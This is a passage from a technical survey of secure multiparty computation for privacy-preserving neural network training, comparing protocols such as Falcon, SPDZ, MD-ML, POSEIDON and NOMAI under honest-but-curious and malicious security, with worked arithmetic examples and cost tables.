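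The saving is larger for whole layers, because a server can add up many products before it masks and sends the total. Multiplying a 128 × 784 matrix by a 784 × 128 matrix takes 12.8 million multiplications, but each server sends only 16,384 numbers, one for each entry in the result. Storage increases, because each of the three servers keeps two numbers for every secret one. At four bytes per number, the 138 million parameters of VGG16, an image-recognition network, take up 0.55 GB unprotected, 1.1 GB on each server and 3.3 GB in total.

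*FALCON* (Wagh, Tople and colleagues, 2020) replaced the garbled circuits with a comparison that works directly on replicated shares. The servers hold shares of a random number and of each of its bits. They add the random number to the hidden number, reveal the sum, and compare the sum with the random number bit by bit. With 32-bit numbers, a ReLU takes ten rounds and 16 bytes per server, while a multiplication takes one round and four bytes. Over a link with a delay of 70 milliseconds, ten rounds add 0.7 seconds per layer, even if the layer has few neurons.

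SecureML took 3.4 days to train the small digit-recognition model. With honest-but-curious servers on a fast local network, SecureNN trained it in about an hour, ABY3 in 45 minutes and Falcon in 10 minutes.

### How far from ordinary training?

Wagh and colleagues also compared Falcon with ordinary training in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, by timing one training iteration on 128 images. Falcon ran on ordinary processors, with three honest-but-curious servers on a local network. The test used two neural networks, AlexNet and VGG16, which have about 60 million and 138 million parameters.

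| Network and images | Trusted, processor | Trusted, graphics processor | Falcon | Slowdown against each baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, small photographs | 0.16 s | 0.028 s | 6.4 s | 40 and 230 times |
| VGG16, small photographs | 0.73 s | 0.064 s | 250 s | 340 and 3,900 times |
| AlexNet, larger photographs | 0.50 s | 0.036 s | 630 s | 1,260 and 17,500 times |
| VGG16, larger photographs | 3.1 s | 0.12 s | 950 s | 310 and 7,900 times |

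The last column overstates how much the cryptography slows training, because it compares runs on different hardware. Watson and colleagues reported in 2022 that Piranha, their platform for running such protocols on graphics processors, trained 16 to 48 times faster than the same protocols on ordinary processors. Dividing the three largest factors in the table by that range suggests that honest-but-curious training would be roughly 80 to 1,100 times slower than trusted training if both used graphics processors. This is a rough extrapolation, because the hardware and the networks differ.

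A more recent measurement points to a similar range for the arithmetic alone. *Federated Inference* (2026) tested CrypTen, a widely used MPC library, with one machine doing all the arithmetic on hidden data. Making predictions with a trained network took 50 to 200 times as long as it did without MPC. This figure leaves out the backward pass needed for training and the communication between separate servers.

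### How a server can spoil a product

When the servers open a result, each receives its missing share from both of the others, so it can detect an altered copy. This doubles the traffic for opening a number, unless one of the two senders sends only a hash.

Multiplication is the step vulnerable to cheating. In the example above, server 2 alone computed the new share 46. If it sends 51 to server 1 and keeps 51 itself, both copies agree and the product becomes 20 without the other servers noticing. *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) studies what a cheating party can do to a model when the protocol assumes that all parties are honest-but-curious.

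One way to detect tampering is to do the computation twice, the second time with everything multiplied by a secret random number $r$. Suppose $r=7$, the correct product is 15, and arithmetic is modulo 100. The servers hold shares of 15 and of $7\times15=105$, which is 5. If server 2 changes the first result to 20, the second should become $7\times20=140$, which is 40. To avoid detection, server 2 would have to add 35 to the second result, and it cannot work out that number without knowing $r$.

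This check has a gap because it computes modulo 100. If server 2 adds 50 to the first result, it must add $50r$ to the second to pass. That is 0 if $r$ is even and 50 if $r$ is odd, so a guess succeeds half the time. Adding $2^{63}$ modulo $2^{64}$ works the same way. Computing modulo a prime avoids the problem, but ordinary processors are fastest modulo $2^{64}$. *Fantastic Four* (Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, 2021) instead adds 40 bits to every number, so the three servers send six 104-bit numbers per multiplication rather than three 64-bit numbers.

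*Aegis* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a roughly twofold slowdown as typical for earlier malicious-secure multiplication and gives two reasons. Techniques designed for arithmetic modulo a prime need inverses, which some numbers lack modulo a power of two, and adapting these techniques doubled the communication. Protocols designed for powers of two from the start still sent more data than their honest-but-curious counterparts. The table gives the total traffic across all servers for one multiplication of 64-bit numbers, including preprocessing.

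| Protocol | Servers, one of which may be corrupt | Corrupt server | Bits per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain replicated sharing | 3 | Honest-but-curious | 192 |
| ABY3 | 3 | Malicious | 1,344 |
| Dalskov and colleagues | 3 | Malicious | 624 |
| BLAZE and SWIFT | 3 | Malicious | 384 |
| Aegis | 3 | Malicious | 192 |
| Dalskov and colleagues | 4 | Malicious | 384 |

The ABY3 figure is a calculation. Its designers described a malicious version but implemented only the honest-but-curious one.

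### Falcon with and without a cheating server

Falcon does implement both. It assumes that at most one of the three servers is corrupt, and it provides security with abort. It also assumes that data owners submit consistent shares, and it does not cover poisoning. The tests used a local network with a bandwidth of 625 MB per second and a delay of 0.2 milliseconds, and a wide-area network with 40 MB per second and 70 milliseconds. Each cell gives the honest-but-curious figure and then the malicious one.

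| Network and images | Hours, local network | Hours, wide-area network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers, digits | 0.17 → 0.56 | 3.8 → 8.0 | 0.016 → 0.088 TB |
| LeNet, digits | 6.1 → 12.2 | 18.5 → 52 | 0.81 → 4.8 TB |
| AlexNet, small photographs | 79 → 282 | 233 → 724 | 7.2 → 43 TB |
| VGG16, small photographs | 843 → 3,050 | 2,090 → 5,260 | 46 → 185 TB |
| AlexNet, larger photographs | 12,300 → 46,300 | 15,400 → 57,100 | 223 → 1,598 TB |
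| VGG16, larger photographs | 5,190 → 19,500 | 6,890 → 24,700 | 156 → 1,012 TB |

Wagh and colleagues extrapolated the training times for the larger networks, including AlexNet and VGG16, from a single iteration, so the figure of 46,300 hours, or more than five years, is an estimate. Trusted training of the same network would take about 42 minutes on the graphics processor in the earlier comparison. AlexNet's total time on the larger photographs is longer than VGG16's only because AlexNet is trained for 90 passes over the data and VGG16 for 25.

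Malicious security multiplied Falcon's running time by 2.0 to 3.8 and its traffic by 4 to 7, although the formulas that Wagh and colleagues derive for Falcon's operations give only a factor of two for traffic. The formulas probably leave out the traffic from making and checking the triples that the servers use to verify multiplications. Falcon takes its malicious multiplication from ABY3 and a similar protocol, and ABY3's malicious multiplication sends seven times as many bits as its honest-but-curious version.

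For the largest networks, though, the servers spend little of their time sending data. Moving 1,598 TB at 625 MB per second takes about 710 of the 46,300 hours, or 1.5%. The rest is mostly local matrix computation, which grows faster with network size than the number of activations does. Activation functions therefore account for most of the traffic and communication rounds, and most of the running time of small networks, but not most of AlexNet's running time on an ordinary processor. Graphics processors would shorten AlexNet's running time, but a protocol that sends fewer bytes would hardly change it.

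### Almost free in theory

Goyal and Song proved in 2020 that, with an honest majority and security with abort, a protocol secure against malicious parties need not use more communication per multiplication than an honest-but-curious one. The parties run the honest-but-curious protocol and check all the multiplications together at the end. The communication for this check grows only with the logarithm of the number of multiplications.

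The central technique is to halve a list of products repeatedly. Suppose the servers have computed $2\times4=8$ and $3\times5=15$ in hidden form, and a cheating server has changed the 15 to 16, so the servers hold shares of a false total, 24 instead of 23. They replace the pair (2, 3) with the line $f(t)=t+1$, which passes through 2 at $t=1$ and 3 at $t=2$, and the pair (4, 5) with $g(t)=t+3$. The product $h(t)=f(t)\,g(t)$ is a quadratic that equals the correct products, 8 and 15, at $t=1$ and $t=2$.

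The servers compute $h(1)=8$ and $h(3)=24$ by hidden multiplication, and take $h(2)$ to be the claimed total minus $h(1)$, which gives 16. Three points determine a quadratic, and these three happen to lie on the straight line $8t$. The servers then draw a random $t$, say 10, and compare the line's value, 80, with $f(10)\,g(10)=11\times13=143$. The line equals $f(t)\,g(t)$ only at $t=1$ and $t=3$, so if the servers draw $t$ from billions of possible values, they almost always detect the false total.

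To check a million products, the servers first give each one a random weight, so that errors cannot cancel, and then draw a line through each pair of factors. Each step halves the number of products to check, so 20 steps leave one. A step uses about as much traffic as two multiplications, because the servers can add up any number of products before sending the result.

Checking for cheating still slows measured systems, partly because two different quadratics are guaranteed to meet in at most two points only when the modulus is prime. Modulo 100, the equation $t^2=0$ has ten solutions (0, 10, 20, ..., 90), so a false result could pass the check at many values of $t$. To fix this for 64-bit arithmetic, designers replace single numbers with polynomials that have 46 or more coefficients. Dalskov and colleagues measured fewer than 22,000 multiplications of such polynomials per second on one processor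 core. They estimated that a related check by Boyle and colleagues needs about a thousand of these multiplications per product when it handles a million products together. That gives about 22 checked products per second, compared with more than 400,000 for Dalskov and colleagues' own three-server protocol. The estimate covers one implementation of one check, and a faster polynomial library would raise the rate.

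Aegis uses the halving trick over such polynomials to reduce multiplication with a malicious server to 192 bits, the same as with honest-but-curious servers. Its comparisons still send much more data when a server is malicious. By the formulas of Lu and colleagues for 64-bit numbers, a ReLU in Aegis sends about 2,700 bits with honest-but-curious servers and about 29,000 with a malicious one, 11 times as many. Part of that extra communication makes Aegis faster on slow networks, because its comparison takes two rounds. Falcon's malicious ReLU takes 11 rounds and sends 2,048 bits at the same number size, excluding preprocessing. The theorem covers computations made up of additions and multiplications, but the fastest honest-but-curious comparisons use other tricks that a cheating server can abuse.

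Rounding also adds communication. Servers store a fraction such as 0.37 as a whole number by multiplying it by $2^{16}$ and rounding, so after every multiplication of secret values they must divide the result by $2^{16}$. A multiplication with this step takes roughly ten thousand bits of communication in Dalskov and colleagues' three-server protocol that protects against malicious servers, and at most 1,152 bits in their four-server protocol.

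### A fourth server

With four servers, each value is split into four shares and each server holds three of them, so no new share depends on an unchecked message from a single server. For example, server 1 lacks the first share and server 2 lacks the second, but servers 3 and 4 both know all four numbers in $x_1y_2+x_2y_1$. Server 3 masks this sum and sends it to a server that can't compute it, and server 4 sends that server a hash of the same message. If server 3 sends a wrong value, the hash does not match. There are six such pairs of shares, so each multiplication requires sending six numbers in total, and one hash can cover millions of messages.

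Dalskov and colleagues trained digit recognisers once with each of the three protocols, using the same software. The table shows the seconds for one pass over the 60,000 images, with one corrupt server in every case.

| Layers | Three servers, honest-but-curious | Four servers, malicious | Three servers, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.2 | 22.1 | 92.7 |
| 2 | 28.2 | 42.4 | 451.5 |
| 3 | 33.8 | 51.1 | 573.7 |

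The four-server protocol took 1.5 to 1.8 times as long as the honest-but-curious one, and the malicious protocol with three servers took 8 to 17 times as long. With four machines running instead of three, total machine time for the two-layer network doubled. On an easier task, telling fours from nines, networks with two and three layers took 8% and 15% longer with four servers than with three honest-but-curious ones, and traffic rose by about a fifth. Dalskov and colleagues describe the speeds as similar, which fits the second task better than the first.

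The fourth server protects the computation against cheating, but it doesn't make the data any safer from collusion. Any two servers can still pool their shares and read everything, and four servers form six possible pairs instead of three. The fourth server must also belong to another independent organisation.

Four servers can also finish training after one of them cheats. When two messages disagree, the servers can narrow the cheater down to two suspects. Earlier designs then gave all the data to one of the other servers, which must be honest, and let it finish alone. This is formally secure, but few data owners would accept it. Dalskov and colleagues instead exclude one suspect and continue with the three-server protocol that protects against malicious parties. If something goes wrong again, the other suspect must be the cheater, and the two remaining servers finish with a protocol for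 honest-but-curious parties. They did not implement this version, but the three-server timings above suggest that one act of sabotage would make the rest of the training around ten times slower.

The published protocol has a security flaw. For speed, it postpones the hash comparison until just before the servers reveal a result. Brüggemann and Schneider (2026) found in *When Trying to Catch Cheaters Breaks the MPC* that a cheating server can use this delay to learn secrets. It sends a wrong number to one honest server, say Ana's, which goes on calculating with it. Ana's server later sends the cheat a message containing the error multiplied by some secret value. Ben's server, which has the correct number, sends the hash of what Ana's message should have been. By comparing the two, the cheat can test guesses about the secret value and sometimes recover it before the servers notice the mismatch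 and stop. The attack also works on two other four-server protocols, Trident and Quad. MP-SPDZ, the most popular MPC software, contained the flaw.

The repair is to compare the hashes inside a separate small MPC that reveals only whether they all match. For security with abort, this adds a constant overhead regardless of the computation's length, but for the version that finishes despite cheating, the overhead grows with the number of consecutive steps, and training has very many. Baum (2026), in *To Catch a Cheater*, made the repair in a system for analysing private data and found a modest overhead that becomes proportionally smaller as the inputs grow. The timings in the table predate the repair, but they should still be close for security with abort.

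### Newer systems

Much recent work on training has aimed to make it faster with honest-but-curious servers. *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k* (2026) packs several numbers into each share so that more parties can take part, and it assumes that most parties are honest and the rest are honest-but-curious. *PraxiMLP* (2025) reports training with three servers that is on average five times as fast over a wide-area network as the systems it was compared with, but it uses a weaker definition of privacy. It splits real numbers into shares instead of whole numbers modulo $2^{64}$, so a share can reveal something about the size of a secret. The design counts as secure if the remaining range of possible secrets is too large to search.

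For malicious servers, the clearest recent progress is in prediction. *Mosformer* (Cheng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) ran the language models BERT and GPT-2 on three servers, one of which may be malicious. Its online phase was at least as fast as those of several honest-but-curious systems, though these timings exclude preprocessing and some of those systems use only two servers. Dong, Chen and colleagues (2025) improved on the method for comparing secret values in Aegis, partly by keeping a running total over the bits. They aimed at slow networks, where the number of communication rounds matters most.

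Training a language model under MPC is harder than running one. *VeilTune* (2026), a system for adapting public language models to private data, trains only a small add-on to the model. It gives two reasons why older frameworks, including Falcon and Piranha, do not suffice. First, they mostly train image classifiers from scratch. Second, language models contain a few unusually large values, and the standard training method tracks some very small ones. Fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of digits after the point, represent both poorly. Errors also persist, because each iteration starts from the previous one's results.

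Dalskov and colleagues had found this problem on a much smaller scale. Many systems use a rounding step that saves communication but occasionally produces a wildly wrong number, and in their tests the chance was as high as one in a million. Training a two-layer digit recogniser takes more than nine million rounding steps per pass over the data, so about nine would go wrong in each pass. Avoiding this requires either a rounding step that sends three times as much data or computing with 72-bit numbers, which doubled the network's training time.

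## What changes when all but one party may cheat?

Suppose two banks want to train a fraud detector on their combined records. The three-server protocols need an honest majority, which for two parties means both, so they would not protect either bank from the other. The banks could hire a third company to run another server, but any two of the three servers can pool their shares and read everything, so each bank would have to trust the company never to collude with its competitor. Liu, Tjuawinata and colleagues (2020), in *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack*, argue that competing businesses need a protocol that remains secure even if all but one of the participants cheat together.

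When all but one party may cheat, a protocol cannot rely on replication, because no other party can be allowed to hold a copy of an honest party's share. It also cannot guarantee a result. The protocols below offer security with abort, so either bank can end the training at any time.

### A hidden code on every number

Most protocols for a malicious dishonest majority descend from SPDZ, which Damgård, Pastro, Smart and Zakarias published in 2012. Each party holds a share of a secret key that none of them knows. For every hidden number, they also hold shares of a code, which is the number multiplied by the key. The table shows the number 20 under the key 17, with arithmetic modulo 101 because SPDZ needs a prime modulus.

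| | First bank's share | Second bank's share | Sum, modulo 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | 40 | 78 | 17 |
| Number | 63 | 58 | 20 |
| Code (key × number) | 90 | 48 | 37 |

To open the number, each bank announces its share of it and keeps its share of the code secret. Suppose the second bank announces 63 instead of 58, so that the number appears to be 25. The correct code for 25 is $17\times25=425$, which is 21 modulo 101, so the second bank would also have to shift the code by $17\times5=85$. Its own share of the key doesn't rule out any value of the key, so it has a 1 in 101 chance of guessing the shift. With a prime of a hundred bits or more, it has practically no chance.

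The banks can test the opened number without revealing the key. Each multiplies the number by its share of the key and subtracts the product from its share of the code. If the number is 20, the results are 98 and 3, which add up to 0 modulo 101. If it is 25, the results are 100 and 17, which add up to 16 modulo 101, so the honest bank stops. Both banks commit to their results before revealing them, so the cheating bank can't choose its result after seeing the other's.

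Adding hidden numbers still takes no messages, because the code of a sum is the sum of the codes. The parties can check millions of opened numbers at once by giving each a random weight and testing the weighted total. This check can wait until just before they open the result, because random masks hide every number opened earlier. If they wait that long in training, however, cheating in the first iteration would go unnoticed until the last. Checking once per iteration catches it sooner and adds very little traffic.

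SPDZ2k, a 2018 protocol by Cramer and colleagues, adapts the method to the arithmetic of ordinary processors. Modulo $2^{64}$, an error of $2^{63}$ shifts the code by 0 if the key is even and by $2^{63}$ if it is odd, so a cheat would go undetected half the time. SPDZ2k therefore calculates modulo $2^{128}$, with the value in the lower 64 bits and a security margin in the upper 64. The same error now shifts the code by $2^{63}$ times the key, which is different for each of the $2^{64}$ possible keys. Yuan and colleagues use these settings, and by their formula, a false value passes the check about once in $2^{58}$ attempts.

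The margin and the codes increase storage. Each party keeps 16 bytes for its share of a number and 16 for its share of the code, or 32 bytes in total, compared with 8 when the parties are honest-but-curious. For a model with 10 million parameters, each party stores 320 MB instead of 80 MB, while trusted training needs 40 MB at four bytes per parameter.

### Why triples dominate

The parties multiply hidden numbers with triples. Suppose they hold shares of 20 and 3, and a triple consisting of the random numbers 50 and 8 and their product, 400, which is 97 modulo 101. They open the differences $20-50=-30$ and $3-8=-5$, which reveal nothing because 50 and 8 are random and secret. The product is then

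$$97 + (-30)\times8 + (-5)\times50 + (-30)\times(-5) = -243$$

which is 60 modulo 101. Each party can compute its share of this alone, because every multiplication now involves at least one public number, and the codes follow by the same steps. A triple works only once. If the banks used the same 50 to mask 23 in a later multiplication, they would open −27, and anyone could see that the two secrets differ by 3.

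Making the triples is much harder than using them. The product of the two random numbers contains two mixed terms, in which each bank holds one factor, and each mixed term needs its own cryptographic protocol. Honest-but-curious parties need only these two terms. Authenticated triples also need a code for each of the three numbers. Each code is the product of its number and the shared key, which adds two more mixed terms, for a total of eight.

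The triple may also be wrong. If a cheating party changes the 97 to 98 before the parties compute its code, the product comes out as 61 and still has a valid code. So the parties test each triple, usually by sacrificing another triple.

SPDZ makes triples with homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to show that the parties encrypted properly. MASCOT, which Keller, Orsini and Scholl published in 2016, replaced both with oblivious transfer, in which a receiver picks one of two messages without the sender learning which. Oblivious transfer needs less computation but a lot of network traffic.

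Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on a dot product, which multiplies the matching entries of two lists and adds the results. Each list held 65,536 hidden numbers. Using two servers on a fast local network, they compared their protocol with one that Damgård and colleagues built on SPDZ2k in 2019. Both protocols assume that one of the two servers is malicious.

| Protocol | Preprocessing | Online |
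|---|---|---|
| Damgård and colleagues, 2019 | 6.2 s, 1,124 MB | 0.047 s, 2.10 MB |
| MD-ML, 2024 | 8.1 s, 1,270 MB | 0.0025 s, 2.01 MB |

MD-ML, by Yuan and colleagues, is 19 times faster than the older protocol in the online phase, but slower overall because its preprocessing takes 29% longer. Preprocessing accounts for more than 99% of the time and traffic in both protocols, and in the older one it uses about 17 KB of traffic per multiplication. Timings for a dishonest majority should therefore include both phases.

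### What MD-ML saved

The 277-fold gap between dishonest-majority and honest-majority protocols comes from a 2020 test by Dalskov, Escudero and Keller, who ran MobileNet predictions on the 2019 protocol. That protocol was slow mostly because of its communication. MD-ML has since reduced much of that communication, so the ratio is out of date. Dividing it by MD-ML's gains would not give a current ratio, because Yuan and colleagues tested MD-ML on other networks.

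In the older protocol, the parties open two masked numbers for every product. MD-ML fixes a random mask for each intermediate result during preprocessing, and the parties keep the masked result public. At a multiplication, they already know the masked inputs and open only the masked output, so a dot product takes one opened number per party, however long the lists are. MD-ML also does the rounding after each multiplication in the same step. The online traffic in the table is still about 2 MB because it includes supplying the inputs.

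For an AlexNet prediction on larger photographs, this cut the online time from 81 to 7.4 seconds on the local network, and from 8.3 hours to about three minutes on a slow network with a 100-millisecond delay. Across the neural networks that Yuan and colleagues tested with both protocols, MD-ML's online phase was 3.4 to 11 times as fast locally and 10 to 158 times as fast on the slow network.

These savings matter most for prediction. A company that answers occasional queries can prepare triples overnight and respond quickly the next day. In training, each iteration starts as soon as the last one ends, so the machines have no idle time to prepare triples, and producing them limits the speed of training. Multiplying a 128 × 784 matrix by a 784 × 128 matrix, a typical operation in one training step for a small digit recogniser, takes 12.8 million multiplications. MD-ML reduces what each party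 sends online from 25.7 million numbers to 16,384. At the rate in the table, however, its preprocessing for this one product would take about 26 minutes and 249 GB of traffic. This is an extrapolation, and triples made for whole matrices could reduce the traffic.

### The same job under both assumptions

Two studies from 2026 each ran the same job in the same software, first with honest-but-curious parties and then with malicious ones. Both honest-but-curious protocols also allow for all but one party pooling what they see, so the ratios between the two settings isolate the effect of active cheating. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* compares the settings for two parties checking a trained five-layer network. The figures for averaging come from the vehicle study by Yuca and colleagues.

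| Job | Measure | Honest-but-curious | Malicious | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking a network | Online time | 183 s | 586 s | 3.2 |
| Checking a network | Traffic | 1.26 TB | 10.88 TB | 8.7 |
| Averaging updates | Preprocessing time | 528 s | 3,166 s | 6.0 |
| Averaging updates | Online time | 841 s | 3,067 s | 3.6 |
| Averaging updates | Total traffic | 31 GB | 286 GB | 9.2 |

Sending 10.88 TB would take about 2.4 hours on the 1.25 GB per second local network used elsewhere in the verification study. Nearly all of that traffic must therefore come from preprocessing, and the 586 seconds are only a small part of the total time.

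Averaging takes 286 GB of preprocessing traffic, even though adding hidden numbers needs no triples. In the software that Yuca and colleagues used, the servers use up one triple to authenticate the mask for each number that a vehicle submits. Two updates of 1.68 million parameters contain 3.4 million numbers, so the preprocessing traffic is 85 KB per number.

Dropping the honest-majority assumption also increases traffic. In tests by Yuca and colleagues, the maliciously secure protocol for a dishonest majority took four times as long as the one for an honest majority and sent about 700 times as much data. They suggest doing the preprocessing while vehicles are parked, which suits a fleet that averages its updates occasionally.

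### Training with a dishonest majority

Liu and colleagues built one of the few systems that train neural networks when all but one party may be malicious. They used it with three parties to train two networks on 60,000 handwritten digits, a dataset many of these systems use. One has a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, and the other is a small convolutional network, which scans images with filters. The table shows the time for one pass over the images on a local and a wide-area network. SecureNN is the honest-but-curious baseline, and the trusted times are for ordinary training without network communication.

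| Network | Trusted | SecureNN, local / wide-area | Liu and colleagues, local / wide-area |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 10 s | 0.13 h / 1.48 h | 0.29 h / 3.99 h |
| Convolutional | 53 s | 0.78 h / 3.54 h | 1.65 h / 8.51 h |

Liu and colleagues put the overhead at about 2.1 times on the local network and 2.7 times on the wide-area one. On the local network, their system takes 100 to 110 times as long as trusted training. Traffic rises much more than time, to 76 times that of SecureNN for the simpler neural network and more than 40 times for the convolutional one. Much of this comes from ReLU. By the paper's formulas, one ReLU sends about 42 KB, against less than 1 KB in SecureNN, partly because every number has at least 145 bits and carries a code. Their system and SecureNN reached nearly the same accuracy.

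The factors of 2.1 and 2.7 cover only the online phase, and the comparison with SecureNN makes them look better than they are. In SecureNN, a third server helps with multiplications during the run, so its time includes work that Liu and colleagues moved into preprocessing and did not time. SecureNN also assumes that at most one party is corrupt, so the factors combine two changes, from snooping to cheating and from one corrupt party to all but one.

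By a rough estimate, the missing preprocessing would take about two weeks for each pass over the images with the simpler network, compared with 17 minutes for the online phase. It would also generate about 210 TB of traffic. One pass takes about 12 billion multiplications, counting both the predictions and the corrections to the parameters. The estimate assumes one triple for each multiplication, made at the speed that Yuan and colleagues measured for the 2019 protocol with two servers. Using more processors or making triples for whole matrices would shorten the preprocessing, and adding a third party would lengthen it. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, preprocessing would still take more than a day per pass.

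### Estimating the effect of training

*SecDVA* (Wang, Yang et al., 2026) considers a company that wants to know how much a dataset would improve its model before paying for it. The seller wants to keep the data private, and the buyer wants to keep its model and test examples private. The seller also gains from exaggerating the data's value, while the buyer gains from learning about the data without paying. Since there are only two parties and both have a motive to cheat, the setting calls for malicious security with a dishonest majority.

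Wang and colleagues call the obvious solution impractical for realistic applications. That solution is to train the model on the seller's data under two-party computation, test it before and after, and reveal only the difference. The seller would first commit to the dataset so that it could not swap in better data for the test. Training a large model takes a lot of computation even in the trusted setting. Under malicious security, every matrix product, activation function, normalisation step and parameter update adds cryptographic work, as does checking the commitment. Wang and colleagues note that even a network with two convolutional and two ordinary layers took more than 3.5 hours to train in an efficient honest-but-curious system. They did not time the two-party version, but the triple estimates above support their judgement.

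SecDVA estimates the result of training instead. A large network's outputs change almost in proportion to small changes in its parameters, so SecDVA can calculate where training would end up by solving a system of equations instead of running many iterations. It solves the system in batches of 32 examples and uses a sample of 1% of the data to correct for the links between batches. It then measures how closely the change that the seller's data would cause matches the direction the buyer's task needs.

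Wang and colleagues also use a dealer, which they suggest could be the platform where the two companies trade. The dealer prepares the triples and similar material but takes no part in the online phase, so it never receives shares of the data or the model. It must be honest-but-curious and must not collude with either company, while both companies may be malicious. Because the dealer can pick random numbers and hand out shares with their codes, the companies no longer need the resource-intensive protocols for mixed terms. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, their basic tool for looking up values in hidden tables sends no more data than its honest-but-curious counterpart.

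Even so, the calculation took 8,572 seconds (nearly two and a half hours) and 6,674 GB of traffic, including preprocessing. SecDVA ran on a single processor thread and computed only on the last attention layer of ViT-Tiny, a small image-recognition network. The estimated change in the parameters pointed in nearly the same direction as the one computed without protection, with a cosine similarity of 0.933. The companies learn the value of the data but do not get a trained model.

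The dealer also weakens the protection, because the buyer has to trust this third company not to collude with the seller. The dealer knows the random numbers behind every mask, so by colluding, the two could subtract the masks and read the buyer's model.

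## Can the users run secure training themselves?

The systems in the last two sections rely on a few servers run by separate organisations, or on a dealer both sides trust. A company that trains on its users' phones may have no such partner, but it has many thousands of devices whose owners are mostly strangers to one another. *MPC for Tech Giants (GMPC)* (2022) gives a general MPC protocol for this setting, in which a powerful server does most of the work and weak users can send messages only through it.

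MPC among the users would also hide the model parameters, which a company may regard as its property. Secure aggregation cannot hide them, because every user receives them to train the model.

### A key split among everyone

*POSEIDON* (Sav, Pyrgelis and colleagues, 2020) has every participant take part in the whole computation. It encrypts the model homomorphically, so the parties can calculate with it but not read it, and splits the decryption key so that decryption takes all of them together. In each iteration, every party computes an encrypted gradient from the encrypted model and its own data, which stay on its premises. The parties add up the gradients, and one of them updates the model. They can do only a limited number of multiplications in a row before they have to refresh the encryption, which also requires all of them. With ten parties, one refresh takes 0.09 seconds and 6.5 MB.

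POSEIDON assumes honest-but-curious parties and stays secure even if all but one of them pool what they see. On ten servers with a fast network, training a three-layer digit recogniser took 5,283 seconds for 1,000 iterations, or 5.3 seconds each. A smaller network that classifies breast tumours took 0.9 seconds per iteration. The figures for 50 parties, such as 175 hours to train on small colour photographs, are extrapolations.

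On the digit task that SecureML introduced, Sav and colleagues reported that training took 73 hours with three parties, about 70 times as long as with SecureNN. Part of the difference is that their system tolerates two colluding parties instead of one. Protection against malicious parties would add more time. Sav and colleagues suggested zero-knowledge proofs and repeated computation for this, but did not measure either.

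POSEIDON needs every party for each refresh, so it suits a group of ten hospitals but not a million phones, where one empty battery would halt the training.

### Several values in one share

*NOMAI*, a system by Sun, Sadia and Roy Chowdhury, splits the users into small committees instead. Each user secret-shares their training data with one committee, and the server secret-shares the current model with all of them. Each committee computes gradients on its shares, and the committees combine their results so that the server learns only the total over all users.

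The committees save work by packing several values into one share. Shamir's scheme hides a secret as the height of a curve at one point, and packed secret sharing hides several secrets as the heights of one curve at several points. Suppose five members want to multiply 3 by 5 and 4 by 6. The curve $f(x)=2x^2-x+3$ has height 3 at $x=0$ and height 4 at $x=1$. The curve $g(x)=x^2+5$ has heights 5 and 6 at the same points. Each member receives the heights of both curves at one point, different for each member, and multiplies the two heights.

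| Member's point | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of 3 and 4 | 9 | 18 | 31 | 48 | 69 |
| Share of 5 and 6 | 9 | 14 | 21 | 30 | 41 |
| Product | 81 | 252 | 651 | 1,440 | 2,829 |

The five products lie on the curve $f(x)g(x)$, which equals 15 at $x=0$ and 24 at $x=1$, so one multiplication per member gives both answers. Real systems calculate modulo a large prime and choose the curves at random, so a single share reveals nothing.

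Five points are just enough to determine the product curve, and multiplying two such products would take nine. The members therefore convert each product back to a simpler curve, for which each of them sends one number to every other member. Packing also lowers the number of colluding members that a committee can withstand. Five members withstand two if each share holds one value, but only one if it holds two. In general, a committee that withstands $t$ corrupt members and packs $l$ values into a share needs

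$$n = 2(t+l-1)+1$$

members. This way of multiplying uses no triples, so the users need no joint preprocessing. They supply the random numbers for rounding along with their data, and a polynomial replaces ReLU, which avoids comparisons of hidden numbers.

### How large must a committee be?

An attacker with 1% of 100,000 users controls 1,000 devices, enough to fill many committees if the attacker could choose where to place them. NOMAI prevents this by using a public random number to choose the committees after users have sent masked shares of their data. Users then give their committee what it needs to remove the masks.

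If 1% of users are corrupt, a random committee of 43 has 0.43 corrupt members on average. It can withstand 12 if it packs ten values into a share. The chance of 13 or more is about 3 in $10^{16}$, so the chance that any of the 2,300 committees has too many corrupt members stays below one in a trillion, the limit that Sun and colleagues set. If a quarter of the users are corrupt, a small committee could easily have a corrupt majority, so the committees must be much larger. The table gives each member's computing time per iteration for 100,000 users, with honest-but-curious members.

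| Corrupt users | Committee, digit network | Time | Committee, million-parameter network | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43 | 0.28 s | 103 | 1.7 s |
| 5% | 67 | 0.69 s | 139 | 2.0 s |
| 10% | 97 | 1.3 s | 185 | 2.5 s |
| 25% | 341 | 11.7 s | 341 | 5.4 s |

For the digit network, the committee grows eightfold from the first row to the last, and the time grows 41-fold because each member of a larger committee exchanges numbers with more people and works on more users' data. The time therefore depends heavily on the assumed corruption rate, and a dishonest company could raise the actual rate by registering fake users.

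Almost all of the 100,000 users serve on a committee, since 2,300 committees of 43 need 98,900 members. Each committee handles the data of about 44 users. Ten times as many users would form roughly ten times as many committees, each with roughly the same load. Committees grow slightly, from 37 members with 1,000 users to 49 with a million, because more committees mean more chances of a bad one. The time per iteration rises only from 0.21 to 0.34 seconds.

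The largest speedup that Sun and colleagues report also partly reflects the number of machines. For the million-parameter network and a million users, NOMAI's time per machine is 90 million times shorter than Falcon's, but NOMAI uses about 950,000 machines and Falcon uses three, which accounts for a factor of more than 300,000. For the digit network, NOMAI's committee members together spend about 334,000 seconds per iteration, more than the 265,000 that Falcon's servers would need.

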